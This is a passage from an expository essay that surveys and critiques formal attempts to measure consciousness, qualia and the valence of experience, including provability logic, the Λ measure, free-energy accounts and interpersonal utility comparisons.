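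Marchal then limits $p$ to sentences of the form "some number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test. If such a sentence is true, the machine will eventually find the number and prove the sentence. He needs this restriction to derive physics from the logic, because he thinks the observable world must consist of what all possible computations make certain from the inside. For these sentences, Z1 contains the principles about $P$ that the machine can prove, and Z1* contains all the true ones. X1 and X1* do the same for $O$. Marchal places qualia among the formulas in Z1* but not Z1, and among those in X1* but not X1. These formulas would be true of the machine's experience, but the machine couldn't communicate them by proof.

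### Does unprovability explain feeling?

This proposal is attractive because it predicts a familiar predicament. People are sure that red looks a certain way to them, but they can't prove it to anyone or fully describe it. A machine that studies itself also can't prove some truths about itself, and we can show this without assuming that it contains anything mysterious.

But the formulas in the gap don't much resemble qualia such as the look of red or the pain of a burn. For example, let $p$ be a tautology such as "two is even or two is not even". The machine proves $p$, so $Pp$ amounts to the claim that the machine is consistent. That claim is true but the machine can't prove it, so $Pp$ belongs to Z1* but not Z1.

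"Incommunicable" also means different things in the two cases. Anyone can state in plain English that the machine is consistent. The machine only lacks a proof, which another machine with one more axiom can give in a line, so unprovability depends on which axioms a machine has. The privacy of a toothache seems to depend instead on who has the toothache. Similarly, Mary in her black-and-white room doesn't lack a proof that roses are red, and an extra axiom wouldn't show her what red looks like.

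Marchal could answer that he already assumes some machines have experiences, and that the logic describes only what such machines can say about them. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that he assumes the feeling and uses the logic only to set some limits on how a subject can talk about it. Marchal proposes comparing his derived physics with quantum mechanics as a test, but a match would support his account of the physical world without showing that the leftover formulas are felt.

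The logic also can't be used to compare amounts of experience. Solovay's theorem applies to every sound machine that has the usual axioms of arithmetic and lists its theorems by a computable procedure. A program that uses ordinary set theory can prove far more than one that uses only arithmetic, including that the arithmetic program is consistent. Yet both have the same G and G*, and therefore the same S4Grz, Z1 and X1. If these logics describe experience, they describe it identically for every such machine, so they give no basis for ranking one machine's experience as greater or more painful than another's.

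The logic's theorems don't distinguish one quality from another either, because the letter $p$ can stand for any sentence of the right kind and a theorem must hold for all of them. The colour maps in earlier sections, by contrast, at least place orange between red and yellow. Researchers could rank machines by how much the machines can prove, but they would need a separate argument to show that a machine that proves more also feels more.

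### Cognitive calculi

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also write $B$ for believing and $K$ for knowing, but they add these symbols to logic directly instead of defining them in terms of arithmetic. They add symbols for perceiving, intending, desiring and other attitudes too, and call the result a cognitive calculus.

RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* explains how to build a cognitive calculus. We start with an ordinary logic, in which the truth of a compound sentence depends only on whether its parts are true. "It is raining or snowing" is true if either half is true. "Ann believes it is raining" doesn't work this way, since Ann can believe it on a dry day. So we add symbols for attitudes and rules for reasoning with them. One possible rule is that an agent knows whatever she could prove from what she knows. Logicians often explain knowledge using the possible worlds that fit what someone knows,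 but a cognitive calculus doesn't use them. "Knows" and "perceives" get their meaning entirely from the rules of inference.

The first of these calculi formalised a well-known test for children. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room, and then watches Anne move the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Children under about four usually say the box. To answer correctly, a child needs a belief about a belief:

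$$B(\text{child},\, B(\text{Sally},\, \text{the marble is in the basket})).$$

*Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) lists other uses for the same family of logics, such as modelling how people give in to temptation against their own principles.

In 2018 Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Paul Bello used one of these calculi to write CA, a set of axioms for what they call cognitive consciousness. The axioms connect attitudes to one another; under one of them, for example, anyone who knows something also believes it. Unlike IIT's axioms, they are formulas from which a computer can derive theorems. But they don't describe what it is like to believe or perceive anything, so a system could satisfy them whether or not it had experiences.

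### Measuring thoughts with Λ

Bringsjord spent part of the summer of 2017 debating IIT with Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch at a series of workshops, and he and Govindarajulu devised Λ (Lambda) there as a rival to Φ. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness* (2019) gives a draft definition. Λ is a function that takes an attitude and a number as inputs and produces another number:

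$$\Lambda : M \times \mathbb{N} \to \mathbb{N}.$$

$M$ is the set of attitudes and $\mathbb{N}$ is the set of natural numbers. The input number selects a kind of complexity, and the output is the highest complexity of that kind among the agent's attitudes of that type at a given time.

| Entry | What it counts among the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|
| $\Lambda[B,0]$ | How many layers of attitudes there are, as in beliefs about beliefs |
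| $\Lambda[B,1]$ | How many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" there are |
| $\Lambda[B,2]$ | How complex the parts that mention no attitudes are |
| $\Lambda[B,3]$ | The longest gap between times that one belief mentions |

There is a similar row of entries for knowledge, another for intentions, and so on.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's example of the second kind of complexity uses the definition of a limit, which students meet at the start of a calculus course. A function $f$ has the limit $L$ at $c$ if

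$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\;\; \exists \delta > 0\;\; \forall x\;\bigl(0 < |x-c| < \delta \to |f(x)-L| < \varepsilon\bigr).$$

In words, for every margin of error there is a distance such that $f(x)$ stays within the margin whenever $x$ is within that distance of $c$. The formula has three alternating layers and begins with "for every", so logicians classify it as $\Pi_3$. If Ann knows that Ben knows this definition, and she has nothing else in mind, then $\Lambda[K,1] = 3$.

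Suppose Ann instead knows that Ben is in agony. "Ben is in agony" contains neither "for every" nor "there is", so $\Lambda[K,1] = 0$. This result is intended, because the measure depends on the logical form of what someone knows and ignores how anything feels. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu state that cognitive consciousness includes "not even the slightest nod" to qualia.

### Insects, statistical machines and detectives

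Bringsjord and Govindarajulu conclude that Λ is zero for insects. They also conclude that it is zero for AI systems that consist entirely of statistical machine learning, because they think these systems contain no beliefs or intentions for the function to apply to. Humans score far above chimpanzees and dolphins, because only humans seem able to form third-order beliefs. For example, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu believe that the reader believes that they believe Palo Alto is in California.

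Fictional characters can also score highly. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter", the detective C. Auguste Dupin works out what a thief believes about the beliefs of the police searching for the letter. We can translate this reasoning into formulas and count their layers, although Dupin never existed and never felt anything. This result would be absurd for a measure of phenomenal consciousness, but it is natural for Λ, which can be calculated from a description of someone's attitudes alone.

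But if a description is enough for Dupin, the zero for statistical machines is harder to justify. Nobody has found formulas written in human brains either. We credit people with beliefs because of what they say and do, and language models trained by statistical methods have since answered many written versions of the Sally test correctly. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu can reply that a right answer doesn't prove that a model has a belief about Sally. They would then need a way to tell which systems have beliefs that also applies to children and chimpanzees, and the definition of Λ doesn't provide one.

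The draft also has technical gaps. The entry for time depends on the unit, since a belief that connects Monday with Friday scores 4 in days and 96 in hours. Adding a redundant "there is" to a $\Pi_3$ formula can make it look more complex without changing its meaning, so the definition has to specify that we count the simplest equivalent formula. If an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows, she knows formulas of every complexity, so there is no maximum. The draft's diagram of Λ includes $\Lambda[B,4] = \infty$, although the function is supposed to produce only natural numbers.

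There is also no rule for combining the entries. If one agent has $\Lambda[B,0] = 3$ and $\Lambda[B,1] = 1$, and another has the two numbers reversed, the definition doesn't determine which is more cognitively conscious. As with the octopus and the jay, we would need weights to rank them. The draft supplies none, although it refers to "the degree" of cognitive consciousness as if there were a single scale.

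*The Theory of Cognitive Consciousness, and Λ (Lambda)* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2020) gives a fuller account, with twelve axioms in CA and measurements of Descartes as well as Dupin. Λ still has several dimensions. In 2023, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and James Oswald based an account of general intelligence on the theory, a use that fits Λ's original purpose.

That purpose is clearest in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *Towards a Computable & Harnessable Model of Consciousness*. They call a model of consciousness harnessable if the systems it ranks as more conscious are also generally more useful. One of their working conditions is that a conscious system must distinguish three beliefs about the same event: "the second tallest person sees a flower", "that person on the right sees a flower" and "I myself see a flower". Someone could believe the first two without realising that they are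 that person. This is a good test of self-awareness, but usefulness is a poor guide to experience, since a migraine is one of the more vivid experiences people have and makes them worse at almost everything.

Schleisman and Levin, in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, challenge a broader habit among AI researchers of assuming that consciousness emerges from complex matter. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu avoid the simplest form of this mistake by giving what they measure its own name. But a reader who sees only that insects have "zero consciousness" could still wrongly conclude that insects feel no pain, since a Λ of zero is compatible with any amount of pain.

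### The disagreement with Φ

The 2019 draft contrasts Λ with Φ by describing Φ as all or nothing, so that an agent either is phenomenally conscious or is not. This is wrong about IIT 4.0, in which Φ comes in degrees. In *Consciousness Conundrum* (2024), a Mind Matters podcast interview, Bringsjord himself talks about higher and lower readings of Φ, though he also says that phenomenal consciousness is either on or off. The two claims are compatible, because consciousness can be either present or absent and still vary in degree when present. But then having degrees doesn't distinguish Λ from Φ.

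In the interview, Bringsjord imagines two household robots. One has separate modules for cooking and laundry, and the other uses a single integrated system for both. He thinks IIT implies that the second is more conscious, and that any sensible person would say neither is conscious. Many people will share his intuition, but he oversimplifies the theory. Under IIT, consciousness depends on the hardware and not the program, so integrating the software would make little difference if both robots ran on ordinary computers.

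Another of Bringsjord's examples shows how much the two measures differ. A person in pain may think, "I am in pain now, I don't want to be in pain in an hour, so I will take a tablet." He points out that we can go up a level and believe that we are perceiving our pain. Λ can count those levels. The count would be the same for a mild ache and an unbearable one if the person had the same thoughts about each, and it would drop if the pain became so bad that they stopped thinking about it.

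### Axioms from meditation and samples of colour

The logician Henk Barendregt and the cognitive neuroscientist Antonino Raffone based their axioms on Buddhist insight meditation. They describe consciousness as a stream of separate moments, each made up of an input, a mental state and an action. A rule determines which moment or moments can come next. Barendregt had based an earlier model of the mind on his own practice, including more than ninety days of intensive retreats over seven years, according to his *Mysticism and Beyond*. Meditators learn to notice "there is fear" without judging it or acting on it, and the axioms represent this as separating the input, mental state and action. The axioms give a precise form to something that practised observers report, and they can define several kinds of suffering. But meditators may perceive separate moments because they have learned to look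 for them. The axioms also provide no unit for comparing one person's suffering with another's.

In the Calculus of Qualia, a series of self-archived papers begun in 2022, Paul Merriam tries to include experiences themselves in the notation. The word "blackness" refers to a quality, while a printed sample, █, is supposed to produce the quality in the reader without referring to anything. This has some appeal, because a sample of red would show Mary something that no description could. But the samples work poorly as terms in a proof. *Calculus of Qualia 7* consists largely of "theorems" that Merriam obtained by prompting an AI chatbot. One states that if a first sample differs from a second and the second differs from a third, then the first differs from the third. This fails if the first and third are both black. When Merriam questioned the theorem, the chatbot withdrew it and "proved" the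 opposite, but later in the paper it gave a new proof of the original. The samples couldn't settle which was right because the calculus has no fixed rules for reasoning with them. If it had such rules, a logician could replace each sample with a letter and every proof would still work, so the colour would contribute nothing to the logic. Printing the same sample for two readers also wouldn't show that it looked the same to both.

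## Is there a formula for how good or bad an experience feels?

Integrated information theory allows someone in agony and someone enjoying a warm bath to have the same Φ. Albantakis and colleagues list affect among the properties that an experience can lack, so none of their axioms or postulates concerns it. Valence can be positive or negative, while Φ is never below zero. If the theory is right, some part of the cause-effect structure must correspond to the badness of a pain, though Grasso and colleagues don't yet say which part. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* gives the example of an alarm that someone experiences as noisy and displeasing. Adding up the parts of the structure to get Φ loses the information that the experience is displeasing.

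Other researchers have directly studied valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Some want an equation that predicts how people say they feel, and others claim to have found what feeling good or bad consists of.

### Predicting happiness from small gambles

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they asked "How happy are you right now?", and people answered by moving a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. This equation fitted the answers best:

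$$H_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j.$$

$H_t$ is happiness after trial $t$, and $w_0$ is the person's baseline. $CR$ is the certain reward, if the person chose it. $EV$ is the expected value of a chosen gamble, meaning its average payout. $RPE$ is the reward prediction error, which is the actual payout minus the expected value. The other weights measure how much each of these affects that person's happiness, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the effect fades.

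Suppose $w_2$ is 4 points per pound and $w_3$ is 6. Someone takes a gamble that pays £2 or nothing with equal chances, so its expected value is £1. If they win, the prediction error is £1 and their happiness rises by 4 + 6 = 10 points. If they lose, the prediction error is −£1 and their happiness falls by 2 points (4 − 6 = −2). The average $\gamma$ was 0.61, so about 8 per cent of either effect is left five trials later.

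For a gamble that has paid out $R$, we can combine the last two terms into

$$w_3R - (w_3 - w_2)EV.$$

The weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expectations, so a given prize feels worse the more someone expected it. Winning £2 in a gamble that would otherwise have paid £1.60 adds 8.4 points instead of 10. But high expectations also help, because looking forward to the result adds $w_2EV$ before the person learns the result.

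The people in the scanner started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, yet their average happiness went from 60 to 54, which was not a significant change. The equation accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues then ran three more experiments:

- They showed 22 people their total earnings throughout, in case the ratings were really guesses about how much they had won. The weights followed the same pattern.
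- They hid about half the results from 21 people. Expectations raised happiness even when the result stayed hidden.
- They put a shorter version in a smartphone game, where 18,420 people gave over 200,000 ratings. The pattern held again.

Weights from the scanner experiment predicted ratings in the other experiments less well, accounting for a median of at least 23 per cent of the variation. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the original results.

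The prediction error may instead have predicted happiness because, in gambles, it is usually larger when a win is more surprising. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the two by varying the size of a prize independently of the chance of winning it. People were happier after less likely wins, and the size of the prize made no difference. For example, a 20 per cent chance of 10p has an expected value of 2p, so winning gives a reward prediction error of 8p. An 80 per cent chance of £1 has an expected value of 80p, so winning gives an error of 20p. On Blain and Rutledge's account, the 10p win should make people happier, because it tells them more about their chances. Other people's outcomes also matter. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal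 outcomes lowered average happiness even for the person who got more.

All these equations predict people's reports of how they feel. Researchers fit the weights to each person's slider ratings, so the results are in that person's slider points, and a computer can calculate them without feeling happy. The experiments also involved only small sums of money, so they don't show how to calculate the badness of a toothache, which can hurt just as much when the sufferer fully expects it.

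### Valence as falling free energy

A more ambitious proposal comes from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a general theory of the brain. It assumes that an organism has a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations, and that it acts and learns so as to keep a quantity called free energy low. For sensations $s$, free energy is

$$F = D - \ln p(s).$$

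$D$, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best ones available given its model and sensations. The other term, $-\ln p(s)$, is surprise, which is higher when the sensations are less probable under the model.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

$$V = -\frac{dF}{dt}.$$

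If $D$ is zero and the organism's sensations go from a probability of 0.1 to one of 0.5, free energy drops from 2.30 to 0.69, so valence is positive on the way. Joffily and Coricelli also use the *change* in this rate to tell emotions apart:

| Free energy is | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Falling faster and faster | Hope |
| Falling more and more slowly | Happiness |
| Rising faster and faster | Fear |
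| Rising more and more slowly | Unhappiness |
| Starting to fall after rising | Relief |
| Starting to rise after falling | Disappointment |

They tested whether valence could help an organism learn. A simulated agent received 320 results from a slot machine whose chance of paying out was sometimes steady and sometimes switched between 90 and 10 per cent. When valence was negative, the agent gave more weight to recent results. It handled the switches about as well as a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. This shows that the quantity is useful, but the agent didn't report any feelings, and the simulation gives no evidence that it had any.

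As an account of how experiences feel, the definition has a serious problem with lasting pain. If free energy is high but constant, valence is zero, and Joffily and Coricelli accept that a neutral state can be highly surprising. Someone whose back has hurt at the same level for an hour would then feel neither good nor bad. A defender could say that real pain always fluctuates, but this doesn't help if we want to know how bad the hour was overall. Adding up valence from time 0 to time $T$ gives

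$$\int_0^T V\,dt = F(0) - F(T),$$

which depends only on how the hour began and ended. If free energy returned to its starting level, fifty minutes of torture in between would make no difference to the total.

The definition also seems to conflict with the gambling experiments. A surprising win should raise free energy and therefore feel bad, but people enjoy it. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that successful predictions go with good feelings in studies of perception, while in gambling a favourable prediction error feels good. Supporters of the free-energy principle can reply that organisms "expect" whatever they want, so a win fulfils a deeper expectation while violating an ordinary one. That may be right, but they need to identify the deeper expectations without looking at what people enjoy. Otherwise they could explain any result by choosing expectations to fit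 it.

Later accounts in this framework often tie valence to precision, which is roughly how confident an organism is in its predictions. *What is mood?* links valence to the precision of beliefs about the consequences of one's own actions, so that good feelings go with growing confidence that those actions will have predictable results, and bad feelings go with helplessness. In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Casper Hesp and colleagues simulated an agent that estimates how well its plans are working and infers from changes in that estimate whether it is in a good or a bad state.

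This account explains a surprise win better, because winning may make someone more confident in their choices. It also fits the distress of a patient who has tried everything for a bad back. But a patient who knows that a tablet will work in twenty minutes can be confident about what to do and still be in pain. Supporters would have to say that some lower part of the brain still lacks confidence, and explain why that feels like back pain rather than doubt.

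*Metacognitive Feelings* describes theories based on changing prediction errors as providing "a computational equivalent of valence". The phrase fits because the formulas describe a job that good and bad feelings might do in a learning organism. We would need a further argument to show that whatever does that job feels like something.

### The symmetry theory of valence

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a non-profit organisation, has a theory of valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. According to Closer To Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism*, QRI holds that mathematics can precisely represent the structure of an experience and that valence is a real, well-defined property of conscious states. According to QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, its co-founder Michael Edward Johnson proposed in 2016 that the symmetry of the mathematical object representing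 an experience determines how good the experience feels. QRI presents this as an exact law of nature that applies to every conscious system.

A symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was, such as swapping red and green in the circle of four hues. The theory doesn't say that people enjoy looking at symmetrical things, although QRI counts our liking for symmetrical faces and buildings in its favour. The symmetry has to belong to the object that represents the whole experience. To test the theory, researchers would need:

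1. the physical facts that determine an experience;
2. a rule for turning those facts into the right mathematical object;
3. a way to calculate how symmetrical the object is;
4. separate evidence of how the person feels, such as a report.

Only the last is available, and QRI treats the first two as unsolved problems. Its researchers have proposed using brain scans as a substitute for now. They would break brain activity down into the brain's natural patterns of resonance, like a chord into notes, and calculate how well the patterns harmonise. They predict that creating large-scale harmony in the brain should feel good even if the usual pleasure centres are suppressed. Checking this prediction would be a good test of the substitute, and a clear failure would count against the approach. QRI's description of the theory includes no results from such a test.

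The theory needs a measure of *approximate* symmetry, because brains are never perfectly regular and a small irregularity can remove most of an object's exact symmetries. A square, for example, has eight symmetries, including the one that leaves everything in place. If we move one corner slightly in a random direction, it typically has only that one. Different measures of approximate symmetry could rank the same two experiences differently. The theory also needs a neutral point. An object can't have less than no symmetry, but an experience can be much worse than neutral, so something has to determine how much symmetry corresponds to feeling neither good nor bad.

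The choice of mathematical object to represent an experience also matters. QRI admits that infinitely many objects could carry the same information about an experience, if the rule for interpreting them changed to match. Some of these would be more symmetrical than others. QRI suggests choosing the object that needs the least transformation from the physical facts, and thinks plausible candidates would not differ dramatically in symmetry. QRI would have to show this, because otherwise the same experience could be pleasant under one description and unpleasant under another.

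Even with the right mathematical object to represent an experience, it isn't obvious why symmetry should feel good. Johnson has called this step an educated guess. Epileptic seizures involve unusually synchronised brain activity, and although a few are blissful, others are terrifying. A supporter can fairly reply that synchrony in the brain is not the same as symmetry in the experience, but this also weakens any support the theory could get from finding harmony in the brain scans of happy people.

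### How much worse can pain get?

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, also of QRI, and Chris Percy propose in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that extreme ones are common enough to matter for policy. Their claim doesn't depend on the symmetry theory.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, about one value in 3.5 million is more than twice the average. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, and the logarithms of its values form a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those logarithms is 1 (using natural logarithms), about one value in 94 is more than ten times the median.

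In a 2019 online survey, 97 people gave usable answers about the most painful and most pleasurable experiences they could remember. They rated their top two of each kind from 0 to 10, then said how many times more intense the first was than the second. The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that only a few more steps of this size would produce a hundredfold range (it takes just under seven doublings).

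But the gaps between less severe pains might be much smaller. Suppose a person's pains follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and the median ratio between the worst and the second worst is 2. The median ratio between the second and third worst is then only about 1.41, and between the third and fourth about 1.26. So a large gap between someone's two worst pains doesn't show that they have had several other pains separated by gaps as large.

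Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and found that a lognormal distribution matched the answers better than a bell curve. But they rescaled all the ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match concerns the shape of the distribution and not the size of the ratios, which is what matters for a hundredfold range.

In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents described a larger ratio between two pains than their scores implied. For example, someone might rate two pains 10 and 8, which implies that the worse one was 1.25 times as intense, but say it was twice as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that people squeeze very different pains between 8 and 10 because they run out of room near the top of the scale. The scores may also be about right, and "twice as bad" an exaggeration. When people call a sound "twice as loud", that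 doesn't mean a factor of two, so there is little reason to take "twice as painful" literally. We can't tell from the survey which of the two answers is distorted.

There is some evidence that people use the lower part of such scales more evenly. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, in which 56 per cent of participants said they treated the steps of a wellbeing scale as equal. That study concerned how people judge their lives, which may work differently from pain. To reconcile it with their own survey, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale has a "kink", with steps that are roughly equal up to about 8 and much larger above that.

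Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also reply to the objection that a wide range of intensities is just a choice of units. They imagine increasing a person's pain from nothing and counting each step the person notices, until the person can notice no more. Someone with a wider range would report more steps, they argue, so the difference would be real. This is Fechner's method again, and the count may not measure the pain's intensity. If each noticeable step is a fixed percentage increase, as in Weber's law, a hundredfold range has only twice as many steps as a tenfold one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves say that extra pain can be unpleasant even when it is too small for the sufferer to notice.

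### Many mild pains or one severe pain

These disagreements can change which of two outcomes we judge to be worse. Suppose pain adds up over time, and we can prevent either one hour of pain that someone rates 9 or twenty hours of pain that the same person rates 2.

Some specialist scales are meant to be logarithmic. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every five points multiply the intensity by ten, a score of $x$ stands for $10^{x/5}$. The entomologist Justin Schmidt suggested reading his index of insect stings so that each *single* point means ten times as much pain. We can apply both rules to our scores, along with a kinked scale on which going from 8 to 10 is as large a change as going from 0 to 8:

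| Reading of the scale | One hour at 9 | Twenty hours at 2 | Hours at 2 that equal one hour at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | **40** | 4.5 |
| Kinked above 8 | 12 | **40** | 6 |
| Tenfold every five points | **63** | 50 | 25 |
| Tenfold every point | **1 billion** | 2,000 | 10 million |

The larger total in each row is in bold. On the linear reading, we should prevent the twenty mild hours, and the kink is too small to change that. On either logarithmic reading, we should prevent the severe hour. The logarithmic formulas also give a score of 0 an intensity of 1, so we have to treat the absence of pain as a separate case.

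The kink matters more when we compare relief at the top of the scale with relief lower down. On the linear reading, reducing one pain from 10 to 8 removes 2 units, and reducing another from 6 to 3 removes 3. On the kinked scale, the same reductions remove 8 units and 3. With a tenfold increase every five points, they remove about 60 and 12.

We can't tell from the scores alone which reading is right. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend asking people about trade-offs, such as how many pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to get one of the best days imaginable. Researchers could ask similar questions about pain. If someone who had felt both pains would accept thirty days of pain rated 2 to avoid one day rated 9, that would be evidence against the linear reading. It would be weaker evidence of how much the pain itself hurts, because people may also want to avoid the panic and loss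 of control that come with severe pain.

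## Can pleasure and pain be compared between people?

Someone who would accept thirty days of mild pain to avoid one day of severe pain is comparing two of their own pains. Nobody can compare their pain with another person's in this way, because nobody can feel both. Governments still have to weigh one person's comfort against another's whenever they plan a road or set a tax, and philosophers and economists have looked for a way to calculate that trade-off since the eighteenth century.

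### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's unit

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham described a procedure for adding up pleasures and pains across people. The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Bentham also counted fecundity (the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that feelings of the opposite kind won't) and extent (the number of people affected). To judge an act, we add up each affected person's pleasures, subtract their pains, and total the results. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought a judgement became more exact the closer it came to this.

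Bentham gave no unit for the intensity of a pleasure, although a clock can measure its duration and a census can count the people it affects. He noted that buyers of land consider how long they will own it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. He said they never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed the just perceivable increment of pleasure as the unit, on the model of Fechner's noticeable steps in sensation. One increment counts the same whoever feels it, so total happiness is

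$$\iiint dp\,dn\,dt,$$

where $dp$ is a just perceivable increment, $dn$ a person and $dt$ an instant. If five people are each three increments above zero for two hours, the total is 30. Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect machine that would trace a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the curve would be their happiness.

Edgeworth called the equality of just perceivable increments of pleasure "a first principle incapable of proof", but he still argued for it. If you prefer one such increment to another, he reasoned, it must be more pleasant. It must then contain at least two just perceivable increments, which contradicts the assumption that it was only one. This argument assumes that an amount of pleasure you can detect at one level is detectable at every level. Just perceivable increments might instead get larger as pleasure increases, as William James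 suggested they do with sensations.

Edgeworth also compared the principle to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely if we know of no relevant difference between them. Both arguments concern one person's own pleasures. To compare people, he extended the principle to everyone's increments, and argued that economists who let people compare their own pleasures already rely on an unproved equality. We can only infer what others feel, but he thought more measurements could make up for this, the way many readings from a poor instrument can be more accurate than a few from a good one. Averaging removes random errors, but it wouldn't help if one person's increments were all twice as large as another's, because every reading would be wrong in the same direction.

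Edgeworth thought people differed in their capacity for happiness, even when it was measured in equal units. In his view, someone who gets more increments from the same income has a greater capacity, so a society that wants the largest total happiness should give that person more. He thought this capacity generally rose with "evolution". Considering only the next generation's happiness, he deduced that people below a certain capacity should have no children. But he recommended equal shares in a famine, because he thought no amount of refined pleasure could make up for extreme hunger.

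### Can the equality be derived?

In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived Edgeworth's unit from a principle about majorities. If at least half of a population noticeably prefer one option and nobody noticeably prefers the other, then society should choose the first. Suppose there are four people, and let one unit be the largest change in happiness that each of them fails to notice:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
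|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If Ann's and Ben's gains in the first change were slightly larger, they would notice, and the change would be an improvement. If Cara's and Dev's losses were slightly larger instead, the change would make things worse. As long as social welfare varies smoothly, the first change must therefore leave social welfare the same, and so must the second. Together, the two changes take two units from Dev and give two to Ann, so a unit counts equally for both. The same argument works for any two people.

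The derivation is sound, but the principle is hard to accept for anyone who doubts that the smallest noticeable step in feeling is equal for everyone. Suppose Dev's step is much larger than Ann's. A loss that Dev just fails to notice could then be larger than a gain that Ann does notice, but Ng's principle would still count Ann's gain as more important.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, get almost the same result from what people choose. People don't notice very small differences, such as one extra grain of sugar in coffee. Write $u$ for a person's utility, a number that represents their preferences, and $\delta$ for their threshold. They choose $x$ over $y$ only if

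$$u(x) - u(y) > \delta.$$

Textbook economics treats utility as ordinal, meaning that it only ranks options. If people don't notice differences in utility smaller than a threshold $\delta$, any change to $u$ must preserve the number of threshold-sized steps between options as well as their ranking. We can then infer from people's choices that $x$ is at least four steps better than $y$. Argenziano and Gilboa also assume that if only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. It follows that society should maximise the sum of everyone's $u/\delta$, apart from differences smaller than a threshold.

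They object that Ng's principle would justify taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will, which seems deceptive. Ng replies that their formula justifies the same transfer if it has no other bad effects. He also points out that their assumption is plausible only when people are unaffected by what others consume. For example, if my neighbour takes up smoking indoors, his preference shouldn't settle the matter.

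Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a harder case. A wine connoisseur notices many steps between a fine bottle and an ordinary one, while a novice notices few, so the formula assigns the fine bottle to the connoisseur. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn, and that society may gain more steps in the long run by letting the novice practise. That makes the result look fairer, but it doesn't show that more steps mean more pleasure, because the connoisseur may distinguish ten wines and mildly enjoy them all, while the novice is delighted by either bottle.

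Argenziano and Gilboa use the slogan "one person, one jnd", where a jnd (just noticeable difference) is the smallest difference a person notices. The slogan sounds like a voting rule and is easiest to defend as one, since people can support equal votes without believing that every voter cares equally about the result. But if the equality is supposed to be a fact about feelings, we need evidence that one person's jnd feels as large as another's, and a list of thresholds can't provide that.

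### Robbins and the limits of observation

In his short 1938 article *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist Lionel Robbins explained his doubts with a story about an official who tried to teach Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin in India. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but could think of no observation that would prove him wrong. He still thought that governments should usually treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he considered this a moral assumption that economists brought to their work and shouldn't present as a finding.

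In extreme cases, Robbins's doubt is hard to take seriously. If a stranger falls into boiling water while an ant bites you, the stranger is in more pain. The two of you have similar nerves and similar reasons to avoid injury, and the stranger is screaming. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, argues that economists are strongly biased against such comparisons. But evidence like similar nerves and screaming is too coarse to show whether one person's headache is 20 per cent worse than another's, and many policies depend on differences of about that size.

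Economists prefer to rely on people's choices, but ordinary choices don't supply a common unit. Suppose Ann rates option $x$ at 10 and $y$ at 0, and Ben rates $x$ at 4 and $y$ at 7. The totals are 14 for $x$ and 7 for $y$. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, he still prefers $y$, but $y$ now has the higher total, 70 to 50.

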